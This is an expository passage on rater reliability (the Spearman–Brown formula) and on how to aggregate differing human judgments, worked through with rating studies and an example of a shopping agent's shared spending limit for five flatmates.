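Researchers often respond to disagreement by averaging more raters, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much this helps. Let V be the variance of the true average scores across items, and E the variance that individual raters add. The reliability of one rating is ρ₁ = V/(V + E). Averaging k raters divides E by k, which gives

ρₖ = V / (V + E/k) = k·ρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ₁)

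*PainterBench* (2026), a test of how creatively AI models draw, uses the formula to decide how many raters to hire. In an earlier collection of human drawings, a single rating of creativity had a reliability of 0.39. The average of eight raters' scores has a reliability of 0.84. Solving the formula for a reliability of 0.75 gives k = 3(1 − ρ₁)/ρ₁, rounded up, so five raters would be enough for those drawings. If the psychiatrists' coefficients describe single ratings, reaching 0.75 would take between 8 and 32 psychiatrists.

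With a reliability of 0.75, a second panel of the same kind would rank the responses similarly. The individual psychiatrists would still disagree as much as before, because a larger k makes their average more reliable but doesn't reduce E. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) asked people how safe streets looked in photographs. The highest correlation that a perfect prediction could reach with the human scores rose from 0.37 with one rating per photograph to 0.87 with an average of twenty. But two people rating the same photograph differed by at least one point on a five-point scale 74% of the time.

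The same thing could happen with spending limits. Suppose half the customers have a limit of 16 dollars and the other half 256. A panel of 100 people would put the geometric mean at about 64 dollars, and two-thirds of such panels would land between 56 and 74. The result is reproducible, but no customer has a limit near it. At 64 dollars, half the customers reject almost every purchase and the other half accept almost every one.

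Jafari and colleagues call such averaged labels "arithmetic compromises" between coherent but incompatible views. That seems right for the psychiatrists, because an AI system trained on the average of labels from a cautious psychiatrist and one who wants to keep the person talking may follow neither approach well. Averaging is easier to defend when people differ only in degree, as they may on spending, and the differences are small enough that most people could accept the result.

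### Mean, median, strictest member or separate limits

Five flatmates share an account and a shopping agent. Their limits are 8, 32, 32, 256 and 512 dollars, which are 3, 5, 5, 8 and 9 doublings above 1 dollar. Even if the designer knew these figures exactly, they could still choose between several limits for the agent.

| Rule | Limit | Flatmates with a lower limit of their own |
|---|---|---|
| Mean in dollars | $168 | 3 |
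| Mean in doublings | $64 | 3 |
| Median | $32 | 1 |
| Strictest member | $8 | 0 |
| Separate limits | $8 to $512 | 0 |

**The mean** takes into account how far apart people are, which is fair if everyone shares the costs and a limit twice as far from someone's own bothers them more than twice as much. But the answer changes by a factor of more than two depending on whether the limits are averaged in dollars or in doublings. People can also pull the mean toward their own limit by exaggerating. If the strictest flatmate claimed a limit of 1 dollar instead of 8, the mean in doublings would fall from 64 dollars to 42.

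The median would stay at 32 dollars after that exaggeration, and it is the same on either scale. If each flatmate prefers limits closer to their own, at least three of the five would vote for 32 dollars over any other figure. If limits follow a bell curve and the group is large, the designer needs about 57% more people to estimate the median as precisely as the mean. More seriously, the median does not reflect how strongly a minority objects, so it stays at 32 dollars whether the strictest flatmate's limit is 8 dollars or zero.

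**The strictest member's limit** ensures that the agent never overrides anyone. This makes sense when a mistake is irreversible or falls on the person who objects, and Saakyan and colleagues' estimate of wrongly approved items supports a stricter rule for safety ratings. But for the flatmates it gives one person a veto, and the agent would have to ask about nearly everything. It also can't serve as a default for a large population, because it depends on how many people the designer asks. With an average limit of 64 dollars and τ = 1.5, the strictest of five people would typically have a limit of about 19 dollars, the strictest of 100 about 5 and the strictest of 1,000 about 2. In a large sample, the strictest person may also have answered carelessly. A designer who wants a cautious default could use the amount that 90% of people's limits meet or exceed, about 17 dollars here, which stabilizes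 as the sample grows.

**Separate limits** are the natural choice when each person spends their own money. Jia and colleagues give a more serious example, in which the same friendly answer reassures one student but could be dangerous for another who is at risk of dropping out. No common limit on what the system may say would suit both. Each person then needs a separate search of perhaps 20 judgments, although a prior from earlier customers can shorten it.

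The flatmates can't fully separate their limits, because a purchase from a shared account affects all of them. They could still keep all five limits and have the agent ask only the people whose limit a purchase exceeds. For a 100-dollar vacuum cleaner, it would ask three of them. The flatmates would then have to decide whether one refusal is enough to stop the purchase.
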